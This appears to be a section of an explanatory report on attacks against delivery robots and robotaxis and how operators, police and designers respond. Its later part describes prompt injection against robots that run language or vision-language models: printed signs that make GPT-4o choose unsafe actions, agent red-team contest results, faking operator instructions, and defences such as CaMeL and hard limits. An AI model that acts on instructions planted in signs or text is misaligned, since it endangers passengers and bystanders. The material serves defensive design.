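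Onlookers may help a robot even if it doesn't act hurt, as people in San José did when they rescued Kiwibots. Participants who were asked why they had stepped in or set Cozmo upright gave 18 answers about feeling bad for it, but also 14 about wanting it to work, nine about not wanting it to break and six about wanting things in order. A plain statement such as "I have fallen over and can't get up" appeals to the practical motives without pretending that the robot is suffering.

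A robot's anger works, if at all, by frightening people. Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if an angry robot scared a child too much. They suggest that the robot should become angry gradually, only with children who keep ignoring polite requests, and only after other methods have failed. They think a limited display of anger might be acceptable in a school where bullying is a problem, if parents and teachers agree.

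People on a public sidewalk have made no such agreement. The robot would sometimes shout at someone who is deaf, confused or deep in conversation, and the laboratory version started after only 32.5 seconds of blocking. It would also swing an arm at people, who might then have a legal right to hit it in self-defence. Delivery companies should therefore leave out furious anger, although it was the only display that reduced blocking in the experiment.

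Any lively reaction can also become the reason for the attack. Thirteen of the 23 children told Nishiwaki and colleagues that the robot's behaviour made them curious or amused them. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say". Someone filming for an online audience also wants to see how the robot reacts. Varied responses keep a conversation natural, but they give griefers a reason to try again, while a robot that repeats one flat sentence in the same voice makes a dull video.

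Doing nothing avoids this problem, but people who can't tell whether a robot has noticed them may push harder to find out, and onlookers may assume that it's switched off. A short, boring acknowledgement is a reasonable compromise, though nobody seems to have compared it with doing nothing on a real street.

### Whether the public would accept a robot that fights back

The available surveys give no reason to relax the rule that a robot may not injure people to protect itself. Cooney and colleagues surveyed the public about robots that use force to protect a person from an attacker. They left out robots that defend only themselves, because a robot can be repaired or replaced. Respondents rated how acceptable the defender's actions were in eight short animations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey received 299 valid responses from Japan and 249 from the United States.

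Participants in Japan and the United States were most accepting when a humanoid robot used non-lethal force against an attacker with a lethal weapon. They were least accepting when a self-driving car stopped the attacker or when the humanoid used lethal force. The only rating below neutral was for the car, in Japan. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans showed no significant preference between a human and a humanoid.

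The animations made the decision easy, because the robot always identified the attacker correctly and never hit the wrong person. They are still relevant to a robotaxi with a frightened passenger inside, where some people might accept a car that moves to protect the passenger. But respondents disliked the car as a defender, so a robotaxi company should be cautious.

Cooney and colleagues also review a study by Bartneck and Keijsers, which found that people considered it more acceptable for a human to fight back than for a robot. In another study they review, people who watched a video of a large guard robot using a strobe light preferred to see it in a military setting rather than a public one. If a dazzling light seems out of place in public, a delivery company should not expect support for anything stronger.

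### Choosing a reaction

The robot should start with its mildest reaction and keep it short. When somebody has blocked it for about five seconds, it plays one neutral sentence, such as "Excuse me, I'm delivering food." If the person is still there ten seconds later, it repeats the sentence once, then goes quiet. It shows no sadness or anger and leaves as soon as it has a clear way out. Since most people who block robots are curious or distracted, this should settle most encounters.

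If the interference continues and other adults are nearby, the robot can ask them for a specific, safe favour, such as "I'm stuck. Could someone clear the way?" or, after a fall, "Could someone stand me up?" It shouldn't ask them to confront the attacker. It should skip this step if the attacker has a weapon, if the robot is in traffic or if the people nearby are joining in, as groups of children often do.

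Calling a remote operator is the last step because it takes up a person's time, but the robot should still call within about 30 seconds of the trouble starting, or immediately after a hard blow. It should announce the connection only once somebody has answered. If a person is in danger, such as a passenger trapped in a car or a child sitting on the robot's lid, the robot should skip the earlier steps and call at once.

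## Remote operators, repair crews and the police

After a robot calls for help, the outcome depends on the person who answers, the crew that drives out and sometimes the police. If any of them is slow, a two-second attack can keep the robot off the street for an afternoon.

### What a remote operator sees and may do

A knock, a sudden tilt or a blinded camera can alert the control centre. The most general signal is that the machine has stopped making progress. This also picks up attacks that the software doesn't recognise, but it comes late. At about 3:30 a.m. on May 9, 2026, a man grabbed the front bumper of a Waymo at a traffic light in San Francisco's Marina District, and the car stayed where it was. He and a second man took turns hitting the windscreen with a stick-like object. The glass was already cracking when a voice came over the intercom, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困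 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*. A remote assistant had noticed that the car wasn't moving and decided to call the police. If the first blow had triggered an alert, the call would probably have come sooner.

Waymo splits this work between several teams. Its remote assistance agents advise the driving software, for example about an obstruction in the road. They respond only when the software requests help and do not watch the cameras continuously, according to Particle's *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. They don't steer, and the software can reject their suggestions. Only the U.S.-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that remote staff had never done so on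 American roads, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. If advice doesn't free a car, Waymo can send a driver to take the wheel.

Delay is one reason not to steer vehicles remotely. Particle gives Waymo's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad. The picture takes that long to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, so even an operator in America is about 0.3 seconds behind. A car at 5 miles per hour travels 0.7 m in that time, and the operator's reaction time adds to the distance. A 35 kg delivery robot at walking pace can do much less harm, so a delivery company can more reasonably let its operators steer.

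### How many machines one person can supervise

On February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Comparable figures for sidewalk robots are hard to find. Senator Ed Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies 14 questions about remote operators that month, and Senator Markey's office (2026) reported "a patchwork of safety practices" and little transparency.

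Waymo's cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each of 70 agents. If one ride in ten needed a minute of help, an agent would be busy for less than four minutes an hour. Sudden surges are harder to handle. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos stopped in the streets because they could not reach a human, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). If 1,000 cars each needed two minutes of help at once, 70 agents would take almost half an hour to help them all. Organised protesters with enough cones could deliberately cause the same delay.

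Incidents in a small delivery fleet can queue for an operator even on an ordinary day. Suppose one operator looks after 43 robots, each making 20 deliveries a day, and 2% of deliveries lead to an incident that takes 15 minutes to handle. That makes about 17 incidents and 4.3 hours of work in a 12-hour day. If incidents arrive at random, 36% of them will have to wait because the operator is busy with another. If two operators share 86 robots, each has the same workload, but only about 19% of incidents will have to wait. Small companies in neighbouring cities could therefore reduce waiting considerably by sharing a control room.

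### Deciding whether to send someone

The operator's first decision is whether the problem needs a crew, the police, both or neither. The table suggests a rule for each situation.

| What the operator sees | Action from the control room | Crew | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone standing peacefully in the way | Reroute; give the person a contact for complaints | No | No |
| Robot on its side, nobody hostile nearby | Ask a passerby to lift it; check the sensors | If nobody helps within ten minutes | No |
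| Deliberate damage or theft | Save the footage; track the robot | Yes | Report the same day |
| Passenger or bystander in danger | Stay on the line until the danger ends | Yes | Emergency call at once |

A robot that makes 20 deliveries in a 12-hour day, with an incident rate of 2%, averages one incident every 50 deliveries, or every 30 working hours. If each recovery takes 3 hours, the robot's availability is 30 ÷ 33, or 91%. If it takes 1 hour, availability is 30 ÷ 31, or 97%. For ten robots without spares, the faster recovery allows about 12 more deliveries a day.

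Travel takes up much of the three hours, as this illustrative breakdown shows.

| Step | Distant depot, robot repaired before it returns | Local depot, crew brings a spare |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 5 min | 5 min |
| Checking the cameras and sending a crew | 15 min | 15 min |
| Driving out | 40 min | 10 min |
| Loading the robot or swapping it for the spare | 10 min | 10 min |
| Driving back | 40 min | Not counted |
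| Repair | 50 min | Not counted |
| Testing and restarting | 20 min | 20 min |
| Total | 3 h | 1 h |

Customers don't have to wait while the damaged robot is repaired. A crew that carries swappable parts can sometimes repair it on site.

Faster recovery also lets an operator buy fewer spares. An operator that wants to keep ten robots working has a 91% chance of doing so with two spares if recovery takes 3 hours, and a 95% chance with one spare if it takes 1 hour. These figures hold only if robots fail independently, so an operator would need more spares on nights when crowds might disable several at once. At about $10,000 a robot, the second spare costs about $280 a month if it lasts three years, so saving that money would cover only a small part of a depot's cost.

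The larger saving is in crew time. Ten robots at this rate have four incidents a day, and the local depot cuts an hour of driving from each incident. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, this saves $80 a day, or $2,400 a month, which might well cover the rent of a small storeroom.

Most incidents should not need a crew. If nine in ten end after ten minutes because a passerby lifts the robot or it finds a way round, and the tenth takes three hours, the average recovery takes 27 minutes. Availability is then 98.5%, even with the distant depot. Logs should therefore separate recovery times by type of incident, because the average describes neither group well.

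### The Denver egg attacks

Waymo began serving Denver in September 2026, and a man soon started trapping its cars. He stopped his own car in front of a Waymo, placed traffic cones around it and then threw eggs, sometimes from his driver's seat. A Waymo investigator told Detective Joseph Zahradnik that the company had "approximately 30 recorded incidents" involving him, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Waymo authorised its investigators to report seven of the incidents and pursue charges.

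The police had photos, video and the car's registration, which led to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers. Jalopnik infers that the man is angry about losing fares to robotaxis. This is plausible, but nobody has named him or reported his reasons, and he may have other grievances.

Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert considered a man's egging of Waymo robotaxis in Denver a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the office, told The Denver Post. Jablow later said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a way to stop the attacks, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The man had not been charged by December 3, when Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, described the case as still under investigation.

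Whether there was damage depends partly on the cleaning bill, and news reports differ on whether the figure is a total or a cost per vehicle or incident. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), quoting a New York Times report, puts it at about $2,000, and Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy call that the cost "so far", which suggests a total. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* gives about $800 per incident, rising to $2,000 with downtime and labour. Stumpf's "up to $2,000 to clean the egged cars" could mean either.

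Spread over thirty attacks, a total of $2,000 is $67 a car, which is very little for the professional detailing that Waymo says each one needed. At $800 a car, thirty attacks would cost $24,000. The total could instead cover only the seven reported cases, at about $290 each. The published accounts do not resolve the discrepancy, but Waymo could by releasing the invoices.

Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, argued that the losses probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief, according to Head Topics. An operator that wants a prosecution should keep an invoice and a record of lost hours for every attack, even when the mess is minor. Waymo's cars average about 19 rides a day, so a car that spends half a day being cleaned misses nine or ten.

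One person can substantially raise an incident rate. The police report dates from October, so Waymo had been in Denver for about two months at most. If its 100 or so cars there were as busy as those elsewhere, they gave roughly 107,000 rides in eight weeks. One man would then have caused about three incidents per 10,000 rides. Waymo hasn't published how many incidents other people caused in Denver, but if they caused ten, he caused three quarters of the total.

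San Francisco prosecutors linked the man charged over 17 damaged Waymos in 2024 to another case, in which someone stabbed the tyres of a three-car convoy (San Francisco District Attorney, 2024). The man pleaded not guilty.

An incident log should count attackers as well as attacks. Thirty attacks by different people would suggest that a city is hostile, and the operator might respond with tougher cars or fewer night trips, but if one man is behind all thirty, they may stop once he moves away, gets a visit from the police or receives an answer to his complaint. Even a rough match on clothing, vehicle, place and method would distinguish the two situations.

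### Passengers under attack

In January 2026 Doug Fulop was riding home through San Francisco with two other passengers when a man began screaming at their Waymo. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. They called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support stayed on the phone and told them they would be all right with the doors locked, but would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. The riders couldn't drive it themselves because the software doesn't let a passenger take over.

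After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on. This distracted him, and once he had stepped far enough away, the car drove off. The police arrived shortly afterwards, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026).

The support team refused at least partly because of company policy. Waymo's Event Response Team could in principle move a stopped car, but the company wouldn't do it with a person beside the vehicle. Sherman Watson, the passenger in the Marina District attack that May, got the same answer when he begged for help. He was in the front seat when the windscreen shattered, couldn't sound the horn, and thought he would die. The attack lasted about ten minutes. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026).

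A taxi driver would probably have driven off in both cases. In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, said that human drivers are "the captain of the ship" and deal with whatever happens to the car. A robotaxi has no one in that role, and attackers can learn that it will stay put. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed.

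A car that forces its way out can run over someone who has grabbed its bumper, and a crowd like the one that gathered in January includes people who have attacked nobody. If cars ran people down whenever passengers felt threatened, a passenger could also hurt someone by lying about a threat. Waiting has usually worked. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. He felt safer than he would have with a driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

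Two more attacks on occupied Waymos ended without a reported injury. In San Francisco in August 2025, a man allegedly stomped on a windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger in the car (San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025)). Jeff Hunley, a passenger in one of the egged cars in Denver, said he was "more shocked than scared". The worst known physical injury in these five attacks is Watson's possible cut. But five cases are too few to rule out a serious-injury rate as high as 45%, and none of the attackers is known to have had a gun or set the car alight.

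Koopman doubts that call-centre staff could drive cars out of danger, because they would take too long to understand the situation. He suggests that a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better, although the industry has not worked out who would be responsible for their actions.

Such a team could help a car escape without hitting anyone. It could reverse the car if the road behind was clear, as it may have been on the empty street where the two men attacked Watson's car. It could also let the car leave through a smaller gap than usual, since a creeping car needs little room to stop. The software should still be forbidden to drive into a person on its own. A specialist with a live view might be justified in driving into someone at walking pace if the attackers had set fire to the car or were breaking in with a weapon, because a passenger's life would be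 at stake. Waymo would have to set that threshold in advance, publish it and review every use.

Some improvements need no change in how the car moves. Gazetteer SF describes female passengers who got locked out of their Waymo after stepping out while men were jumping on and off it. Support staff should be able to let riders back in. Waymo tells passengers in immediate danger to call 911 or press an emergency button in its app, which alerts support to contact the police. A horn button within a passenger's reach would also help, since Watson had no way to attract attention.

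Waymo's cars have some defences, including evasive manoeuvres, honking, an announcement that someone is calling 911, and door handles that fold in during rides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *After man tries to drive off in a Waymo, company details security* (2025). Evasive manoeuvres need room, though, and a man holding the front bumper blocks the way forward.

### Reporting to the police

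Serve seldom calls the police after an attack, whereas Waymo employs investigators who connect incidents and refer some of them for prosecution. Waymo's approach has changed. Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars* describes Arizona police reports, covering cases since January 2020, in which a man threw eggs at several Waymos and the human backup drivers on board didn't want the police to contact them. After another man punched and broke a mirror, the backup driver told an officer that she would have to ask Waymo whether to press charges.

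Serve's approach saves staff time and avoids giving a teenager a criminal record for a kick. It also makes repeat attackers harder to spot, since the company doesn't try to identify anyone unless there is danger. Waymo could tell Denver police that one man was behind about 30 attacks only because somebody had compared the recordings. A reasonable middle course is to review every recording for repeat offenders but report only theft, serious damage, danger to people and anyone who keeps coming back after a warning.

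What happens after an attack depends heavily on local law. California prosecutors can charge vandalism as a misdemeanour or a felony, depending partly on the damage, and San Francisco prosecutors have used a threshold of $400 per incident. The man accused of the August 2025 windscreen attack faces three counts above that amount and one below it, and his prior convictions make the lower count more serious. He was allegedly already on release in other cases, including one over a Waymo. The same egg-throwing might therefore lead to a charge in San Francisco and a lawsuit in Denver. Before entering a new city, an operator should ask the prosecutor what evidence of damage the office would need.

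Reporting an attack to the police doesn't guarantee an arrest. After a group tore a door off an empty Waymo in Los Angeles in January 2025, police took a vandalism report but made no arrests at the time, although the company said it was working with investigators (Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025)).

### Who gets the footage

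Watson asked Waymo for the video of the attack on his car, but the company refused, saying his request lacked a proper legal justification. San Francisco police had classed the attack as malicious mischief and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo pressed charges, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Watson had feared for his life, but he needed Waymo's cooperation to pursue the attackers. Operators could avoid this dependence by promising riders a copy of any recording of an attack on them, with bystanders' faces blurred, and by sending the police the original.

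These companies also share footage when nobody has attacked the machine, which raises a privacy objection. Waymo contacted the police about reports that passengers were drinking under age and firing gel pellets from one of its cars, and officers detained two 15-year-olds. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* says the company's practice of reviewing footage and alerting police has prompted a wider debate about monitoring. Los Angeles police have also obtained a Waymo's recording for an unrelated hit-and-run. People who never ordered a ride can reasonably object to a private fleet that films their street and shares the recordings.

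Cameras may make people more hostile to robots. Carolyn Marvin cites them among her reasons for blocking robots in Philadelphia, and critics of Waymo mentioned them after the Los Angeles fires, but no study has measured how many attacks they provoke. Cameras also do not reliably deter attacks, since people damaged 17 Waymos in San Francisco despite them. They are most useful as evidence after an attack, and some passengers, including Sorman-Nilsson, find them reassuring. An operator can keep both benefits while sharing only footage of attacks on its machines or on people near them, unless a court orders otherwise. It can also publish how many requests for footage it receives and how many it grants.

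The Denver attacks show how hard it is to keep to that limit. Waymo could program its cars to recognise the Corolla's number plate and turn onto another street before the man got in front of them, which might end the attacks without a prosecution. But to find that plate, the cars would have to read the plate of every vehicle they passed. If Waymo did this, it should immediately delete every plate that didn't match, keep the alert out of police databases and let it expire after a month.

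## Stopping strangers from giving the machine orders

A remote operator sends commands to a robot over a secure link. If the robot runs on a language model, the kind of software behind chat assistants, strangers may also be able to command it by speaking to it, holding up a sign or editing a web page it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the robot's hardware or network.

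### How a sign becomes an order

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text, including the operator's instructions, a passerby's transcribed speech and the contents of a web page, and it generates a response to the whole sequence. A vision-language model also converts images into the same internal form as text, so it can read the words on a sign as well as recognise the sign.

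Developers insert markers to show where each part of the model's input begins. But the model only learns from examples to treat the operator's part as orders and the rest as information, and it sometimes mistakes information for orders. This can happen even when nobody is trying to take control of the robot, for instance if a protester's placard tells robots to leave the neighbourhood and a passing robot obeys.

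Simpler perception software can't make this mistake, because a program that only detects pedestrians and cones can't act on a sentence. People can still fool it with a misplaced cone, but the cone can only make it stop or turn away.

### Misleading signs on drones and vehicles

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, which anyone can download. Both are vision-language models, and in the tests they chose actions for a machine. In one test, a simulated drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing. In another, a driving system looked at street photographs and decided whether to brake, go or turn. In a third, a drone had to find a particular police car. The researchers developed each sign on one set of images, then tried it on images they had held back.

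They also tested printed signs on a small robot car that had another vehicle standing directly in front of it. The right command was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model told the car to go. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose what the attacker wanted.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
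| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving decisions | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL's apparent resistance mostly reflects worse performance on the task. It made the attacker's choice in a third of the driving trials without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading of text. In one robot-car trial, GPT-4o's written reasoning included a possible collision but used the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

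An attacker needs some skill, though sometimes only a little. Plain black-and-white lettering cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 73% to 26% in the landing test on the original images, but only from 92% to 87% in the police-car test. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on the driving system, so passersby might not be able to read a malicious sign and report it.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the system's instructions and could practise on the model beforehand. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The results don't show how a robotaxi would behave with driving software trained by its maker. They are most relevant to companies that let a general-purpose model choose a robot's movements.

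### What contests on software agents found

Researchers have tested software agents far more heavily than robots. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 invented workplaces with simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, and that every model failed repeatedly.

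Attackers who addressed the agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who hid instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that robot designers should worry about signs and web pages at least as much as speech. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

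A follow-up contest covered only hidden instructions, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust.

Current models differ even more. In results published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the 2025 contest, attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open models, whose weights can be downloaded, generally did worse than closed ones. This matters for robots because one that must work without a network connection would probably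 run an open model on board.

Attacks also make an agent less likely to finish its assigned work. In tests on 40 tasks, *INFUSE* (2026) found that an older model, GPT-4o-mini, completed its assigned task in 77.5% of ordinary runs but only 62.6% of runs with injected instructions. An operator that counts only successful hijackings would miss some of these failures.

### Why filters do not settle it

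A filter is a program that checks incoming text or images for suspicious instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft combines filters with spotlighting, which marks untrusted input so that the model can recognise it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Persistent attackers can still get through such defences. In early 2026, attacks on an Anthropic model that operated a computer screen succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, VentureBeat reported.

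Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before release (*GPT-Red*, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 5, released in mid-2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%. On Gray Swan's benchmark at the time, a single attempt against Opus 5 worked 0.2% of the time, and 15 attempts, which a stranger in a lobby can make in a few minutes, worked 2.0% of the time (Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026).

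Better filters also can't distinguish legitimate instructions from hostile ones that look the same. If a prankster copies a road worker's detour sign exactly, a filter that examines only the sign has to accept both or reject both. Making the robot ignore all text would stop the prankster, but the robot would also ignore the road worker's sign.

### Limiting what an order can do

The first defence is to rank instructions by source. Researchers at OpenAI described in 2024 how to train a model to put the operator's instructions above a user's, and a user's above anything it reads on a web page. A model trained this way sometimes refuses harmless requests from a low-ranked source. Because it learns the ranking in training, attackers can also exploit it by faking a higher rank. According to Zou and colleagues, disguising text as the operator's instructions is among the most common successful techniques.

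A stronger defence is to separate planning from reading untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, published in 2025, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted text and returns pieces of information, such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of information and checks it against a set of rules before every action.

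If a user asks CaMeL to email meeting notes to the address in a colleague's message, an attacker who has tampered with the message can't add a step, because CaMeL writes its program before reading the message. The attacker could still change the address, so CaMeL needs a rule that either blocks sending private notes to an address from an untrusted source or requires the user's approval first.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and processed nearly three times as much text. It also can't handle a request whose steps depend on text it reads, such as "do whatever this email asks". A robot that follows a road worker's directions has the same kind of task.

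In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six design patterns, all meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering a consequential action. In the simplest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A delivery robot built this way could choose between waiting, taking a detour and calling for help, so a misleading sign could at worst make it choose the wrong one. However, the robot can't do anything its designers didn't put on the list.

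Meta's "rule of two", also from 2025, is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. It lists three abilities: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An agent may have at most two of them in one session unless a person supervises it. A public robot always reads untrusted input, so it can have only one of the others without supervision. An agent with two abilities can still do harm, since a robot without access to private data could still follow a stranger's directions into a canal.

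Hard limits are checks that run outside the model, in ordinary code or hardware, and that the model can't change. In the robot-car test, a distance sensor wired to the brakes would have prevented a collision regardless of the sign. A delivery robot could have a top speed, a map of permitted streets and a lid that opens only with the customer's code. These limits will sometimes block the right action, for example when a real detour leads off the map. They also don't prevent bad choices that fall within them.

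Human approval covers some of those remaining cases, but it takes staff time and causes delays. Someone who approves a hundred genuine requests for every false one will soon stop looking closely, so designers should reserve approval for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

### A lobby robot that opens a door

A hypothetical robot in an office lobby answers visitors' questions, looks up train times and can open the door to the lifts. Its designers should start by listing every input it receives and who controls each one.

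| Input | Who controls it | Can it authorise opening the door? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Building manager, after logging in | Yes |
| Badge reader | Building's access system | Yes, for the badge holder |
| Button at reception | Receptionist | Yes |
| Fire alarm | Building's wiring | Yes, in an evacuation |
| Visitor list | Receptionist, using details that visitors supply | No |
| Speech in the lobby | Anyone | No |
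| Signs, badges and phone screens seen by the camera | Anyone | No |
| Web pages | Whoever edits them | No |

The visitor list is easy to mistake for trusted input. A receptionist types it, but the visitor supplies the name and the reason for the visit, so a stranger could put an instruction in either field. A photograph of a badge is less reliable than the badge reader's signal, because anyone can print a convincing badge.

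What a stranger can do with these inputs depends on the design.

| Design | Can a stranger open the door with words or a sign? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads everything and controls the lock, with instructions to admit only staff | Yes | Almost nothing |
| The same model, with ranked instructions and a filter | Occasionally | Some harmless requests refused |
| A separate planner that treats whoever is speaking as its user | Yes, by asking | More computing, fewer tasks completed |
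| A lock that needs a badge, the receptionist's button or the fire alarm | No | Visitors without badges have to wait |

The second design is probably not secure enough, even with a strong model. Suppose two determined people a day each make 15 attempts. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 2.3% per 15 attempts, one of them would succeed about every 22 days. At Nemotron's rate, nearly two would succeed every day. The real rates would probably be lower, because ordinary visitors are less skilled than the experts whose attacks Gray Swan uses, but a building manager would hardly accept a lock that opened for one intruder a month.

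The third design fails for a different reason. CaMeL protects a trusted user from untrusted text, but in a lobby the user is the stranger. If somebody asks the robot to open the door, a planner that trusts the speaker will write a program that opens it. CaMeL's rules could prevent this by requiring a signal from the badge reader before the lock opens. The fourth design makes the same check in the lock instead of in CaMeL's software.

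In the fourth design, the model can only send a request to open the door. The lock's own controller opens the door if the reader has accepted a badge in the past ten seconds, if the receptionist presses the button or if the fire alarm sounds. The receptionist's screen should show the live camera picture and the badge result, but not the robot's summary of the conversation, which a stranger can influence. If 60 visitors a day have no badge and each takes 20 seconds to handle, the receptionist spends 20 minutes a day on them. An intruder could still follow an employee through the door, steal a badge or deceive the receptionist, but these methods would work just as well without the robot.

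Even with a secure lock, a stranger may be able to find out who is meeting whom if the robot can search the visitor list. Under the rule of two, the robot shouldn't have both access to the list and the ability to ask for the door to be opened unless someone supervises it. The easy solution is to keep the list at reception and have the robot send visitors there.

### Telling police and road workers from impostors

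The lobby robot can refuse orders from strangers because the building issues badges in advance, but a robot on the street has to obey police officers, firefighters and road workers it has never encountered. Burbano and colleagues likewise argue that requiring proof of identity works for a household smart speaker but not on a public street. They conclude that a machine must judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings and its task.

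Waymo's November 2026 recall over intersections where a person directs traffic shows that driverless cars already have difficulty obeying a genuine officer. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Other traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo finished updating their software on November 6, about two weeks before filing the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

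The car recognised and followed the order, but didn't treat it as still in force once the officer was out of sight. If a car loses sight of whoever told it to stop for, say, 30 seconds, it should stay where it is and call a remote operator. If it simply had to wait until the officer waved it on, an impostor could leave it stuck by signalling it to stop and walking away.

Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. The recall concerned a genuine officer, so it leaves that question open. A uniform, a marked vehicle with flashing lights and other drivers' obedience all make an officer more likely to be genuine, but anyone can buy a reflective vest. The car has to act on a probability, and it can weigh the cost of each mistake as it would for a suspicious cone:

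Obey if p > F / (F + R)

Here p is the chance that the person has real authority, F is the harm from obeying an impostor and R is the harm from ignoring a real officer. Obeying a false order to stop, like stopping for a misplaced traffic cone, causes only a short delay, so the car should stop for almost anybody.

For an order to drive through a red light, the costs are reversed. Suppose, for illustration, that obeying an impostor costs $100,000 in expected crash damage and ignoring a real officer costs $5 in delay. The car should then obey only if the probability that the officer is real is above 99.995%. It can lower that threshold by using its sensors to check that the intersection is clear and then creeping forward. If this cuts the expected cost of obeying an impostor to $20, the threshold falls to 80%.

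Strangers should therefore find it easy to make a machine more cautious and hard to make it less cautious. The drawback is that anyone in a safety vest can delay a robotaxi, as anyone with a traffic cone already can. Such delays are a nuisance, but they are much less dangerous than letting a stranger send the car through a red light.

When an order would last a long time or give someone access, a remote operator can confirm it through a second channel. For a road closure, the operator can call the police dispatcher on a number the company already has, not one provided by the person at the scene. Cities could also share their lists of permitted roadworks, although these would not include emergency repairs. These checks take minutes, so they suit road closures better than urgent situations such as fires.

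If somebody who appears to be a police officer orders a robotaxi to pull over and unlock its doors, the car should pull over at once but keep the outside handles locked until a remote operator has confirmed who the person is. The passenger should always be able to open the doors from inside. After a serious crash or a fire, the doors should unlock automatically, because a delay could kill the passenger.

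A sidewalk robot has much less need to recognise authority. A firefighter who wants it out of the way can push it, as long as its wheels roll freely under a slow, steady push. Such wheels make the robot slightly easier to steal, but thieves can already carry one off.

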